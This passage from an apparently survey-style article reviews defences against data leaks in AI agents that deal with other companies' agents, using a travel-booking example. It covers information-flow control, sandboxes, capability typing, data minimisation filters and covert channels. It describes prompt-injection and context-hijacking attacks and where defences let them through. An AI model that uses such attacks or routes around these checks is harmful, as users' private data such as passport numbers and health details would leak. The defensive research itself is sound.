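With two agents, final outputs leaked less, but the messages behind them leaked much more. In 41.7% of all runs, the final output was clean while a message or the memory contained something it shouldn't have. Leaks occurred in 68.9% of runs, so checking only final outputs would miss about 60% of the runs that leaked. The paper gives the share of violations missed as 41.7%, but that figure is a share of all runs, including those with no leak.

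Attacks made little difference in the main test, where messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attacker and in 66.3% to 70.6% of runs with one. In smaller tests on four agent frameworks, the rate without attacks was only 28% to 35%. The paper attributes this gap to the attacks in the main test, but the rate there was about as high without them, so it probably depends heavily on the set-up. The models are now old, and their leak rates ranged from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large.

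El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish a leak, which is sharing more than a task requires, from a breach, in which data reaches an unauthorised party. If the travel coordinator sends the user's whole profile to her own calendar agent, that is a leak but not yet a breach, although there are now more copies to steal. If the coordinator sends the same profile to the booking agent, it is also a breach, because a stranger now has her health condition.

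Filters on final outputs do not stop leaks through agents' internal messages and memory. A prototype that removed unnecessary fields from both reduced internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4% in 120 scenarios, while task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

### When a stranger runs the other agent

Peters-Gill and colleagues claim control-flow integrity only for trees of agents that all run multi-CaMeL. They leave open whether it holds when agents talk as equals, share memory or exchange messages in loops. The travel assistant's negotiation with the booking agent is such a case, because each reply depends on the last and neither agent is the other's user. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that earlier flow-control designs, including CaMeL and FIDES, assume that tools are trustworthy, an assumption that does not hold for a stranger's agent.

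Some of the protection should carry over. The travel assistant can treat the booking agent as an outside tool with untrusted results and keep its replies out of every planning model. Those replies then can't add steps to the plans of the user's own agents, whether or not the booking agent cooperates. As with FIDES, the booking agent's card remains a weak point, because it serves as a tool description, and control-flow integrity treats tool descriptions as trusted. CaMeL's planning model also needs the format of an answer in advance, but a negotiating agent may ask something the plan doesn't cover.

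Data that the assistant sends out is harder to protect. The assistant can attach a tag to the passport number saying that only the airline may read it, but the tag works only if the recipient's software enforces it. Within her own team, the same interpreter runs on both sides of every request. The booking company may run any software, and the assistant can't check it because A2A keeps a remote agent's workings hidden. A2A's guide for companies requires agents to enforce "appropriate authorization" before sensitive actions but, according to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), doesn't specify how.

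Even an honest recipient may lose the restriction. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) observes that records of where a value came from often don't survive handovers intact. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) reports a related gap in its own system, HCP: once a program had legitimately read a protected text in full, it could pass the text on as an ordinary argument without the label. Returning a reference instead of the text prevented this, but only as long as the program had no other copy.

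Restrictions can also lose detail when one system translates them for another. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. If the agent's credential grants only general permission to send mail, the mail service can check the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. Similarly, a user might release her passport number for a single ticket, and the booking company might record it as passenger data without that limit.

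A willing recipient could restore labels at its own boundary. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that works without access to an agent's inner workings. It records what the agent reads, and anything the agent later stores inherits the combined labels of all that material. The booking company could use such a monitor to keep one customer's data from reaching another, but the user can't make the company do so.

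Signatures can show a recipient whose text is influencing its agent, but they give the sender no control over what the recipient does with the message's contents. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes that the recipient turn the verified source of a message into a label and check that label before any protected operation.

Distributed systems researchers worked on the problem of mutual distrust long before language models. *Securing Distributed Systems with Information Flow Control*, by Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and Mazières, describes DStar, which uses cryptography on the network and the operating system's protections on each machine, so no machine has to be fully trusted by everyone. In another approach, which *Information flow in a distributed security setting* (2019) attributes to Zheng and Myers, each machine has a label showing which policies others trust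 it to enforce. A sender can then withhold data from any machine whose label is too weak. For the travel assistant, someone would have to decide how far to trust each booking company, and a company's description of itself is poor evidence.

The assistant has to make this decision before it sends anything. As Zhou and Zhang point out, revoking access can prevent future reads but can't recall information that a recipient already has. If the user cancels her trip, the assistant can stop answering the booking agent, but the company still has her passport number.

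## How far do sandboxes and capabilities confine received code?

The user can control what the booking company's code does on her machine, though not the software on the company's machines. That code may be a script in a skill or a routine that her assistant's model wrote from the company's protocol document. Unless confined, it runs with her account's permissions and can open the file that holds her passport number. A *sandbox* is an environment that restricts which files, connections and other resources the code inside it can use.

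### Four ways to isolate a program

An operating system runs each program as a *process* with its own memory. A script in a separate process normally can't read the assistant's memory, but it can still open the user's files and connect to the internet. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) limits this access on Linux. Before the script starts, it gives the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, a list of the folders and network ports the script may use, and the kernel blocks all others. If the rules name particular addresses, a separate supervising program checks each attempted connection.

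A *container* gives a program its own view of the file system, made up of the files packaged with the container and any folders that the operator adds, or *mounts*. All containers on a machine share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel weakens them all. A standard Docker container can make outgoing network connections unless the operator blocks them.

A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer, including its own kernel. Lightweight versions, called *microVMs*, emulate only a few devices and start in a fraction of a second. The received code uses the microVM's kernel and can't reach the kernel of the user's computer, so *SideKernel* (2026) rates microVMs as stronger isolation than containers. Amazon's cloud services use them, as do companies that rent out sandboxes for agents. Wang and Zheng, whose tool relies on the shared kernel, recommend a microVM when mutually hostile customers share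 a machine.

*WebAssembly* is a portable format for compiled programs. A WebAssembly module can read and write only its own block of memory. It has no built-in way to open a file or a connection, so the program that loads it must supply a function for each such operation. A module given no functions can only compute a result from the data it receives.

| Isolation | What received code can read by default | What it can send by default | What the operator must configure |
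|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process | Everything the user's account can read | Anything, to anyone | Limits on files and network access |
| Container | Files packaged with it and mounted folders | Usually anything it can read | Mounts, passwords and network access |
| MicroVM | Files on its virtual disks | Nothing, unless it has a network device | Disk contents, passwords and network access |
| WebAssembly module | Its own memory | Only its result | Which functions and folders it gets |

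These defaults vary between products, and hosted microVMs often come with a network connection. Speed also affects the choice of sandbox, because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. Wang and Zheng report start-up times of about 6 milliseconds for their restricted process, 100 for a Firecracker microVM and 300 for a Docker container without administrator rights.

### Network access and mounted credentials

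Strong isolation, such as a microVM, doesn't protect private data that the operator puts inside the sandbox. If an operator mounts her whole documents folder so that a booking script can save itineraries there, the script can also read the passport scan she keeps in that folder.

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) is an open-source system that runs each agent job in a microVM without a network card. Every connection must go through a program on the host machine, which checks the destination against a list of permitted hosts. If the destination isn't on the list, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. When the system copies the user's working folder into the microVM, it leaves out common types of credential file.

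Code in the microVM can log in to a service without seeing the password. It gets a placeholder, which the program on the host replaces with the real password in one header of requests to that service. This would protect the user's airline login from a booking script. It doesn't suit her passport number, which the airline is supposed to receive in the booking form itself.

Ghosh acknowledges that the system controls which destinations the agent may contact but not what it sends. On most encrypted connections, the host program can read only the destination. A permitted service may also pass data on to others.

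The list of permitted hosts has a more basic weakness for the travel assistant. A script from the booking company needs to reach the company's server, so that server has to be on the list. The list then stops the script from sending her data to third parties, but not to the company that wrote it.

### Isolating the models as well

Sandboxing a script doesn't separate the pieces of information that the assistant's model has read. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) extends isolation to the model by giving each outside app its own instance of a language model and its own memory. A central *hub* asks the user before passing requests between apps.

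One IsolateGPT case study resembles the travel example. A user told a health app about her recent heart surgery, high blood pressure and asthma, then booked a flight through a travel app that requested "any personal user information". In an ordinary system with one shared memory, the model included the medical details in the booking. IsolateGPT prompted the user for permission before sharing her data. When she refused, the travel app received neither the medical details nor her name and email address, so it had to request the missing information.

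In the larger test, about 20% of the 1,598 attacks succeeded against the ordinary system. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a permission request, always with a warning, and could succeed only if the user agreed. Wu and colleagues didn't test how often real users would agree.

The IsolateGPT paper reports that isolation added less than 30% to the response time for 75.73% of queries. Queries that involved several apps took about twice as long, averaging 65 seconds instead of 30 when the apps worked separately and 49 instead of 25 when they exchanged data. These times exclude any wait for the user because the researchers granted permissions automatically. The prototype also started every app afresh for each query. In a sample of the queries, model costs rose by a factor of 1.85. IsolateGPT gave correct final answers as often as the ordinary system did.

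### Capabilities instead of ambient authority

A sandbox usually applies one set of permissions to everything inside it. *Capabilities* can give each piece of code only the access it needs. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. Code can get one only if other code passes it along. CaMeL's capability tags differ because they only describe data.

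Suppose the booking agent offers several travel dates, and the assistant has a routine that picks the ones when the user is free. In a language that enforces capabilities, the routine might look like this:

```
def pickDates(offers: List[Date], isFree: Date => Boolean) =
  offers.filter(isFree)
```

The routine receives the offered dates and one calendar query, `isFree`, which returns yes or no for a given date. It has no general command for opening files. If a hostile document led the model to add the passport file's name to the routine, the routine still could not open the file, though it could under ambient authority.

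Capabilities also make a confused deputy less likely. If the booking agent asks the assistant to attach a file and supplies only its name, the assistant has to find a capability for that file before it can attach it, because the name alone is no longer enough to invoke the assistant's permissions.

A capability can still be too broad. The routine could call `isFree` for every day of the year and return a list of the days the user is busy. The designer could prevent this by giving the routine a query that only works for the offered dates.

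### Permission to read and permission to send

Sandboxes and capabilities are forms of access control, which limits the resources that code can use. Restricting where data goes after the code has read it requires flow control. When code legitimately needs both a secret and an outgoing connection, access control alone can't stop it from sending the secret out.

Suppose a booking script has to check that the user's passport is valid for her travel dates and then ask the company for seats. It needs the passport record and a connection to the company. If the script copies the passport number into the seat request, neither a sandbox nor an ordinary capability system would stop it, because it is allowed both to read the record and to use the connection. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to sandboxing in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*. They argue that the leak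 happens when data moves between two permitted operations, without ever crossing the sandbox's boundary.

Wang and Zheng agree that a single sandbox can't separate private data, untrusted content and outside communication when one step needs all of them. They instead split the step into stages with different permissions, connected by a one-way pipe. One stage could read the passport record without network access and pass only "valid" to the next, which could contact the booking company but not read the record. But Sandlock doesn't inspect what goes through the pipe, so a compromised first stage could pass on the passport number instead.

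### Checking code before it runs

Odersky and colleagues added flow control to capabilities. Their system, TACIT, has the agent write short programs in Scala 3 instead of calling tools directly. Each program runs only if the compiler accepts it.

The check relies on *types*, which describe the kind of value that code accepts or returns. Scala's experimental *capture checking* adds to a value's type a list of the capabilities that the value can use. A function that only turns text into a number has an empty list and counts as *pure*. If it also writes to a file, the file appears in its type. TACIT forbids language features that could hide a capability from the compiler.

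#### The Classified wrapper

Files in folders that the user marks as secret reach the program inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The program can't take the contents out. It can only ask the wrapper to apply a function to them, through an operation called `map`, and `map` accepts only pure functions. For the passport number, two attempts might look like this:

```
passport.map(p => p.trim)
passport.map(p => { seller.send(p); p })
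```

The first line removes stray spaces, and the compiler accepts it. Its result is also `Classified`, so the number stays protected through any further steps. The second line sends the number to the seller. The function in that line uses the capability `seller`, so it isn't pure, and the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs.

The program may hold both the passport number and a connection to the seller. The compiler rules out only code that combines them in this way, which a sandbox couldn't do.

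#### Two outputs and a second model

An agent's model normally reads whatever its programs print. TACIT therefore has two output channels. When a program prints a `Classified` value, the user sees the contents on screen, but the model receives only the text "Classified(****)". Hiding the contents from the model matters because it may run on another company's servers, and Odersky and colleagues assume it could be actively hostile.

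Some tasks still require a language model to read the secret. For these, a program can send wrapped text to a second model that the user trusts, such as one on her own computer, and the answer comes back wrapped. The travel assistant could have the trusted model summarise a medical letter for the user without the main model reading it.

Neither the wrapper nor the second model provides a way to send the passport number to the airline. The agent's programs don't have the permission needed to take a value out of the wrapper. The designer would have to write a trusted function that accepts the wrapped number and sends it only to the airline. This function would declassify the number, and the compiler can't check whether the designer chose the right recipient.

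#### What the tests found

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, and added 11 tasks in which the user asked for the secrets outright or under a false pretext. The table shows in how many trials the agent's output included a secret.

| Model | Type of trial | With the wrapper | Without it |
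|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompt injection | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Request for secrets | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Prompt injection | 0 of 120 | 3 of 120 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Request for secrets | 0 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

The injections rarely worked even without the wrapper, so these trials show little about how well it protects against them. The compiler's rule is better evidence because it applies to any program, whatever led the model to write it. The wrapper didn't hinder the ordinary tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of them with it and 83.3% without it, though the lower figure may partly reflect the test's limits on time and turns.

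Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, the benchmark used to evaluate CaMeL and FIDES. One of 1,926 attacks counted as successful, though the agent had booked the right hotel and just quoted a review that recommended another. They describe the agent's utility as comparable to CaMeL's, but the results are uneven. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%.

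Agents lose little performance by writing typed programs. On customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of programming tasks, MiniMax M2.5 dropped from 43.3% to 41.7%. Depending on the model and task, the compiler rejected between 0.3% and 7.9% of the programs, which the models then had to correct.

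#### What the compiler can't check

TACIT's guarantee doesn't cover external commands that a program runs, because the compiler checks only the Scala code. It also doesn't cover what an outsider might learn from a program's timing. The underlying type system has computer-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues say the restricted form of Scala they use still needs a proof that it prevents leaks as intended.

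The check would suit a routine, because the assistant's own model writes the routine and could do so in Scala. The check doesn't help with a finished program that the booking company supplies in another language.

### Permissions that depend on place and time

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, develops the approach further. A LACUNA program contains gaps that a model fills with code while the program runs. The compiler checks the new code at the place where it will run, so the code can use only what is available there. If the travel assistant's program leaves a gap for comparing fares and makes only the fares available at that point, the model's code can't access the calendar.

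If any line fails the check, none of the code runs, so a program can't reserve a flight in its first line and then fail on a type error in its second. LACUNA also lets a trusted model write new code inside the `Classified` wrapper after seeing the secret, whereas in TACIT the main model has to write that code without knowing what the secret looks like.

Eight of 1,898 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against LACUNA. Zhao and colleagues explain that an attacker can still steer the model into misusing a capability that the task needs. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of the customer-service tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% without it, although Zhao and colleagues describe LACUNA's performance on these tasks as on par with ordinary tool calling.

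Permissions can also last too long. The assistant may need the passport number for ten minutes while it books a flight, then spend an hour discussing restaurants with another company's agent. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system for coding agents that grants a capability for one subtask and revokes it when a trusted signal, such as a passed test, shows that the subtask is finished. PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse a capability afterwards, while an otherwise identical system without revocation allowed them all. The test confirms that the mechanism works, but doesn't measure how often agents misuse old permissions.

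Revoking a permission doesn't remove anything from the model's context, so a model that has already read the passport number can still repeat it to the restaurant's agent. A permission can also be narrower than a subtask. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes capabilities that authorise one exact action and can be used only once.

### Combining isolation with flow control

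Flow control works only if data can't get around the check. A script that opens its own connection bypasses both TACIT's compiler and FlowSeal's check on tool calls. A sandbox blocks such connections, so data can leave only through the checked route. Odersky and colleagues therefore recommend running TACIT inside a sandbox, especially when programs may start external commands. Flow control in turn restricts how data moves between the things the code is allowed to use, which the sandbox does not.

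A sandbox can be combined with the labelling rules described earlier, even for a finished program that nobody can analyse. The assistant could run the booking company's program as a WebAssembly module with no network function and assume that its result depends on every input. If the program receives the passport number, its result is labelled secret and untrusted, and the assistant may not send it to the company without a deliberate release. If the program receives only the company's fares and the public destination, its result isn't secret and the assistant can send it. The program can't add anything from her disk because it has no access to it.

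*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found almost no direct comparisons of isolation and capability systems on a shared benchmark. A designer who can implement only one of them has little evidence about which would prevent more leaks.

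## Can private data be kept out of the exchange altogether?

A booking program can't leak the passport number if it never receives it, and neither can the assistant's model. Flow controls and sandboxes restrict what happens to data after the system has read it. A designer can also reduce how much data reaches the conversation.

### Withholding, replacing and abstracting

*Data minimisation* means limiting personal information to what is needed for a stated purpose. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation require organisations to do this. An assistant can do it in three main ways.

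| Method | What the assistant's model receives | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the field | Nothing about the user's employer | The booking doesn't depend on it |
| Replace it with a placeholder | `passport_1` instead of the number | The airline needs the exact value, but the model doesn't |
| Abstract it | "Free in the second week of May" instead of the calendar | The seller needs the gist |

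Many requests need little personal detail. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) took real messages to chatbots and searched for the most protective version that still produced an acceptable answer. With GPT-5, they could replace 85.7% of the personal details with neutral markers and make another 8.6% vaguer, leaving 5.7% that had to stay. With Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, 69.7% of the details had to stay. Two other models that tried to guess the hidden details recovered 3% to 8% of those replaced with markers and 6% to 15% of those made vaguer, depending on the dataset.

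These figures are about asking a chatbot for help. An airline needs a real passport number however capable its model is.

### Choosing the data before the conversation starts

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version of this protection for assistants that talk to outsiders. One model, the *minimiser*, reads the user's task and selects the stored items that suit it. A separate model with access only to those items then talks to the third party. If the third party asks for anything else, the user decides whether to share it.

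The minimiser never receives the third party's words, so they can't influence its selection. This matters during *context hijacking*, an attack in which the third party invents a situation to make a disclosure seem appropriate. With Gemini Ultra, an ordinary agent protected 94.4% of the private items when asked plainly but only 45.2% under this attack. AirGapAgent protected 97.2% when asked plainly and 96.7% under attack, but it shared only 88.7% of the items that the task required, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary agent.

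The test conditions were fairly favorable to the design, since each conversation consisted of a single multiple-choice question and Gemini Ultra had also produced the answer key. With open-ended questions and a harder set of tasks, protection under attack fell to 84.2%.

A vague task weakened the minimiser much more. When it was given only the task's general area, such as "recommendations", average protection against plain questions fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. The travel user would therefore be safer asking for a direct flight to Lisbon than asking for help with her holiday.

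### A filter in each direction

Selecting which items to share isn't enough if a task needs only part of an item, such as the free days in a calendar. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) therefore abstract the user's data, and also filter incoming messages.

The incoming filter translates whatever the booking agent writes into a structured language with a closed vocabulary, meaning a fixed list of field names:

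1. A language model converts the message into these fields. Most fields accept only an option from a list, a number, a date or a fixed combination such as two dates. A few accept free text, for names that nobody can list in advance.
2. An ordinary program discards every field that isn't in the vocabulary and every value of the wrong kind.
3. The program replaces the remaining free text with identifiers such as `hotel_1`. It restores the real names when the assistant replies.

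The checks in steps 2 and 3 are deterministic, so no wording in a message can make the program skip them. The conversion in step 1 is done by a model and isn't deterministic. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that the program catches any mistakes the model makes, but it can only catch errors of form. If a hostile message led the model to record €89 for a room that costs €145, the program would accept the price.

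The outgoing filter sits between the user's stored data and the assistant. When the assistant looks something up, another language model rewrites the result according to fixed rules before the assistant receives it. This model receives only the raw data and the rules, not the booking agent's messages or the assistant's query, so the booking agent can't steer it through the conversation. The design assumes that the stored data is trustworthy, but a calendar invitation from a stranger may not be.

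#### Where the rules come from

Claude Sonnet 4 derived both sets of rules from logged conversations, using two invented users for each type of task. It learned the vocabulary only from harmless conversations, because attacks might have added fields that no booking needs, such as a full medical history. For the abstraction rules, it compared harmless conversations with attacks to learn where acceptable disclosure ends. The vocabularies have between 112 and 217 field names, and the abstraction rules for travel are 109 lines long.

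#### One booking request

The paper traces a message similar to those the travel assistant receives. In it, an outside agent offers two hotels in Berlin, then asks for the user's employer and usual travel budget.

| Part of the message | What reaches the assistant |
|---|---|
| 15 to 18 March | The two dates |
| The first hotel's name | `hotel_1` |
| Four stars, €145 a night, breakfast included | The same facts, in separate fields |
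| Praise for the hotel's spa | Nothing |
| Request for the employer's name | Nothing, because the vocabulary has no such field |
| Promise of a 15% to 20% company discount | Nothing |
| Request for the budget | A field saying that the agent needs the budget confirmed |

To answer, the assistant looks up the user's details and passes them through the outgoing filter. In the paper's example of a family holiday, the filter replaces a street address with "Departing from Paris area" and two medical check-ups with dates when the family is unavailable. It blocks the passport details and lets the trip budget of €8,000 through unchanged.

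These rules would handle the travel user's calendar well, and they would let accessibility needs through, so the hotel would learn that she needs a step-free room. But they would also reveal her budget ceiling to the seller and withhold her passport number from the airline. A designer could easily correct the budget and passport rules, but only after noticing that they don't match what this user wants.

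### How well the two filters work

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the design on ConVerse, the benchmark of travel, property and insurance tasks discussed earlier. The table shows the travel results. Its last column gives the share of required parts of the trip that the assistant planned during the privacy attacks.

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded, without → with filters | Security attacks that succeeded, without → with filters | Trip planned, without → with filters |
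|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% → 7.8% | 55.3% → 3.3% | 96.6% → 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% → 9.2% | 32.6% → 2.3% | 90.5% → 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% → 7.3% | 4.4% → 1.1% | 95.2% → 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% → 8.1% | 19.0% → 1.2% | 83.1% → 96.2% |

All four models leaked at about the same rate with the filters, although their rates differed widely without them. This suggests that the protection comes mostly from the design, not the model's own judgement. Few defences against manipulation lower task completion so little, though the filters do sometimes lower it. Averaged over all three types of task, GPT-5's completion rate fell from 96.6% to 91.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 still leaked in 16.8% of privacy attacks.

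Each filter helps by itself. In the travel tests with GPT-5, privacy attacks succeeded 29.3% of the time with only the outgoing filter and 20.7% with only the incoming one. The incoming filter alone stopped nearly all the security attacks.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also compared their design with an adaptation of AirGapAgent, which either shared each item in full or withheld it. Privacy attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time against the adaptation and 5.5% of the time against their two filters. The researchers credit abstraction for the difference, but the adaptation also had no incoming filter. The 29.3% success rate against the outgoing filter alone is a fairer comparison and still favours abstraction by a wide margin, although it comes from a larger set of users.

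The remaining privacy leaks usually happened because a rule allowed too much detail, such as naming rock climbing and scuba diving where "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. None involved an attacker defeating the checks. Most of the remaining security failures were sales pitches for real insurance products that the user hadn't asked for, which got through because a valid offer fits the vocabulary whether or not it serves the user.

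Abstracting data can also make it false. In one of the paper's examples, the user pays €95, €45 and €180 a month for three insurance policies, a total of €320. The filter described this as a "moderate range" of €100 to €200. The model that graded privacy gave the resulting reply 9 out of 10, but an insurer would have quoted for the wrong budget.

### What a fixed language means for received protocols

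Under Agora, the stranger may write the protocol document, and the assistant's model reads it. With the incoming filter, the user's side instead fixes the language, and the stranger's text has to fit it. If the booking company's document listed a field for medical needs and the language had no term for them in its vocabulary, the request would never reach the assistant. The assistant's model receives only listed options, numbers, dates and identifiers, which leave almost no room for a hidden instruction.

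The booking company doesn't have to cooperate. It can keep writing ordinary English, and the filter converts it. That makes the design easier to introduce than a new standard, which both sides would have to adopt.

But a closed vocabulary prevents agents from handling requests nobody planned for, which they could otherwise do by negotiating their own protocols. If the user wants to take a bicycle on a night train and the vocabulary has no field for bicycles, the seller's answer is filtered out before the assistant can read it. Someone then has to extend the vocabulary, and each new type of task needs its own vocabulary. Identifiers also hide useful facts. The assistant can't consider a hotel's reputation if it knows the hotel only as `hotel_1`. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect the approach to work less well for open-ended collaboration or writing code, where much more of the exchange is free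 text.

The filters also reduce the savings that make Agora attractive, because a routine runs without calling a model and each filter adds a short model call per turn. For frequent bookings, a designer could recover some of the savings by having the assistant's model write a routine from the approved vocabulary rather than from the seller's document. The routine would then have no field for anything the vocabulary leaves out. This would work only with sellers that send structured data, because free text still needs a model to convert it.

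### Values the model never reads

A placeholder can get a passport number to the airline, which neither abstraction nor withholding can do. Like a variable in FIDES, it lets the model specify where the value goes without reading it.

Most research on this is about a different threat, namely the company that runs the language model. An assistant that uses a hosted model sends its whole context to that company. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection*, address this with a system called Trustworthy Virtual Memory. It works in a loop:

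1. A local model finds private values in the material and replaces each with a reference.
2. The hosted model reasons with the references and writes a tool call such as `lookup(patient=h7)`.
3. A local program puts the real value back and runs the call.
4. The system replaces private values in the result before the hosted model receives it.

Simple masking lacks steps 3 and 4. On questions about hospital records, private values reached the hosted model in 78.5% of trials without protection and in at most 1% with this system. One-way masking leaked just as little, but only 45% to 59% of its programs ran successfully, compared with 88% to 92% for this system. On a shopping task, the system still leaked in 7% to 12% of trials. These counts cover only exact or nearly exact copies, and the references also reveal when two values are the same.

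The form of the placeholder strongly affects whether agents can complete their tasks. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) tested agents on software tasks that involved private file paths and passwords. With generic markers, the agents completed 2.5% of the tasks. Typed placeholders raised this to between 21% and 39%, depending on the model. SlotGuard keeps the shape of a file path and replaces a password with an invented one of the same format. With this method, the agents completed 90% to 100% of the tasks. None of 852 planted credentials leaked. Xia and Park stress that this isn't full anonymisation, because the preserved format and the surrounding text can still reveal private information.

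*AOHP* (2026), a version of Android built for agents, adds a protected vault that can also work with values the agent cannot read. The agent can ask the vault to compare or format a value, or to type it into an approved form. The only security test consisted of five checks on one specially prepared payment app, and AOHP passed all five.

A vault would suit the travel assistant's passport number. The booking agent could persuade the model to write the placeholder into a message, but the model couldn't write the number itself. However, if the local program replaces the placeholder with the real value regardless of who receives the message, the booking agent still gets the number. The program therefore needs a rule that fills in `passport_1` only for the airline. This problem doesn't arise in the tests of Trustworthy Virtual Memory and SlotGuard, because the tools that receive the real values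 are trusted.

The vault is less helpful for the budget ceiling, since every refused fare still tells the seller something about it.

### Who decides what a task needs?

All of these designs depend on correctly judging what the other side needs, which language models do poorly. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to choose directly which details to keep, abstract or remove, then compared their choices with the best version their search had found for GPT-5. The most common error was revealing too much. The models tended to abstract details they could have removed, even when the instructions said that removal protects more.

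People also disagree about which version of a message is more private. Zhou and colleagues asked at least five people to compare each pair of versions, and in over half of the cases, fewer than 80% of them agreed. A rule that suits most travellers may therefore be wrong for a particular one.

Rules written in advance can at least be inspected and corrected, unlike a judgement that a model makes afresh in each conversation. They were also tested on users whose conversations had played no part in the learning. For these users, 9.1% of privacy attacks on GPT-5 succeeded, compared with 6.4% for the others. When the rules were learned from half or a quarter of the training conversations, at most one attack in 12 succeeded. But the new users were planning the same kind of trip in the same benchmark, so these results don't show how well the rules work when a seller asks for something unfamiliar.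 Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that real training conversations would be hard to obtain and would record what people did, which may differ from what they would want on reflection.

The two filters fail differently in unfamiliar cases. The incoming filter drops any seller's question that falls outside the vocabulary, so at worst the user loses a booking. The outgoing model has no specific rule for an unfamiliar kind of private data, so it has to guess whether to withhold it.

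### Harmless answers that add up

Answers that are harmless individually may be harmful in combination. Lahjouji and Colaco call this *compositional leakage* and consider it the risk that single-step checks address least. The family in the firewall example is travelling from the Paris area with two children, a wheelchair user and a strawberry allergy, and can't travel on 10 or 12 June. The filter had removed every name, but few families fit that description. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't assess such combinations, though the closed vocabulary limits how many fields a seller can ask about.

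In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) measured the problem when data is split among several agents. In their example, one agent holds customers' names, another their purchases and a third their insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can infer that a man is monitoring himself for a heart condition he hasn't been diagnosed with.

In 119 such scenarios, agents that just reasoned before answering refused 31% of sensitive queries on one model and 39% on another. Agents that also considered what the questioner might already know and want refused 89% to 97%, but then only 53% to 62% of harmless requests succeeded. When agents shared their records of past questions and each had a veto, they blocked 86% to 90% of sensitive queries, and 66% to 70% of harmless requests succeeded. The attacker started with a correct plan for combining the answers, so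 real attackers would probably do worse.

The travel user's situation is partly reversed, because her assistant holds all the data and each seller learns part of it. The airline gets her dates and passport number, and the hotel learns that she needs a step-free room. If one travel group owns both, it can join the two records by name. Her assistant could keep a list of what each company has received, but it can't tell which companies share data.

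A single seller can also learn most of her calendar by asking about one week after another. The outgoing filter can't detect this because it receives only its rules and the current piece of data. Keeping the conversation away from the filter protects it from manipulation but also hides what the assistant has already disclosed. An ordinary program could keep count without reading any messages, for example by releasing availability for no more than three weeks per trip.

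## What can still leak through the channels that remain?

An assistant that sends a seller only a few free dates and a choice of fare still reveals something about its user, because both depend on her private data. Its designer can't close this channel without making the booking impossible, but can limit how much information it carries.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the *service*, on confidential data. The service needs the data to do its job but might pass it on to the service's owner. Preventing this is the *confinement problem*. A leak usually leaves no evidence, unlike a malfunction, which produces wrong results.

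Access control can't solve the problem, because the customer has to let the service read the data. The customer can stop the service from writing to its owner's files or sending its owner messages. But the owner has to receive a bill, and the service could encode some of the data in the amount. Lampson estimated that strict rules on the form of the bill could reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take much more than that.

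In the travel example, the service might be a fare-comparison program that the booking company supplies. It runs in a sandbox on the user's computer, has access to her maximum budget and places an order. The sandbox can block every other connection, but it has to let the order reach the company.

Lampson classed the bill as a legitimate channel. He reserved the term *covert channel* for things "not intended for information transfer at all", such as a program's effect on how busy the computer is. Later authors also apply the term to data hidden in legitimate messages.

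Forbidding a program to call any other program would stop it from leaking, but Lampson considered this impractical. He instead proposed *masking*, in which the customer determines everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer works out the bill from a published price list, and the service can only accept or reject the job. Similarly, the travel assistant could write the order itself rather than let the company's program do it.

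Masking a covert channel can add a lot of overhead, because the system may have to slow the program down or generate false activity. Lampson suggested reducing this overhead by merely limiting the channel's capacity when customers can accept some leakage. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

### Counting leakage in bits

Researchers measure capacity in *bits*. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Three bits distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities, so a choice among eight equally likely offers carries three bits. In general, a choice among *N* options carries at most log₂ *N* bits.

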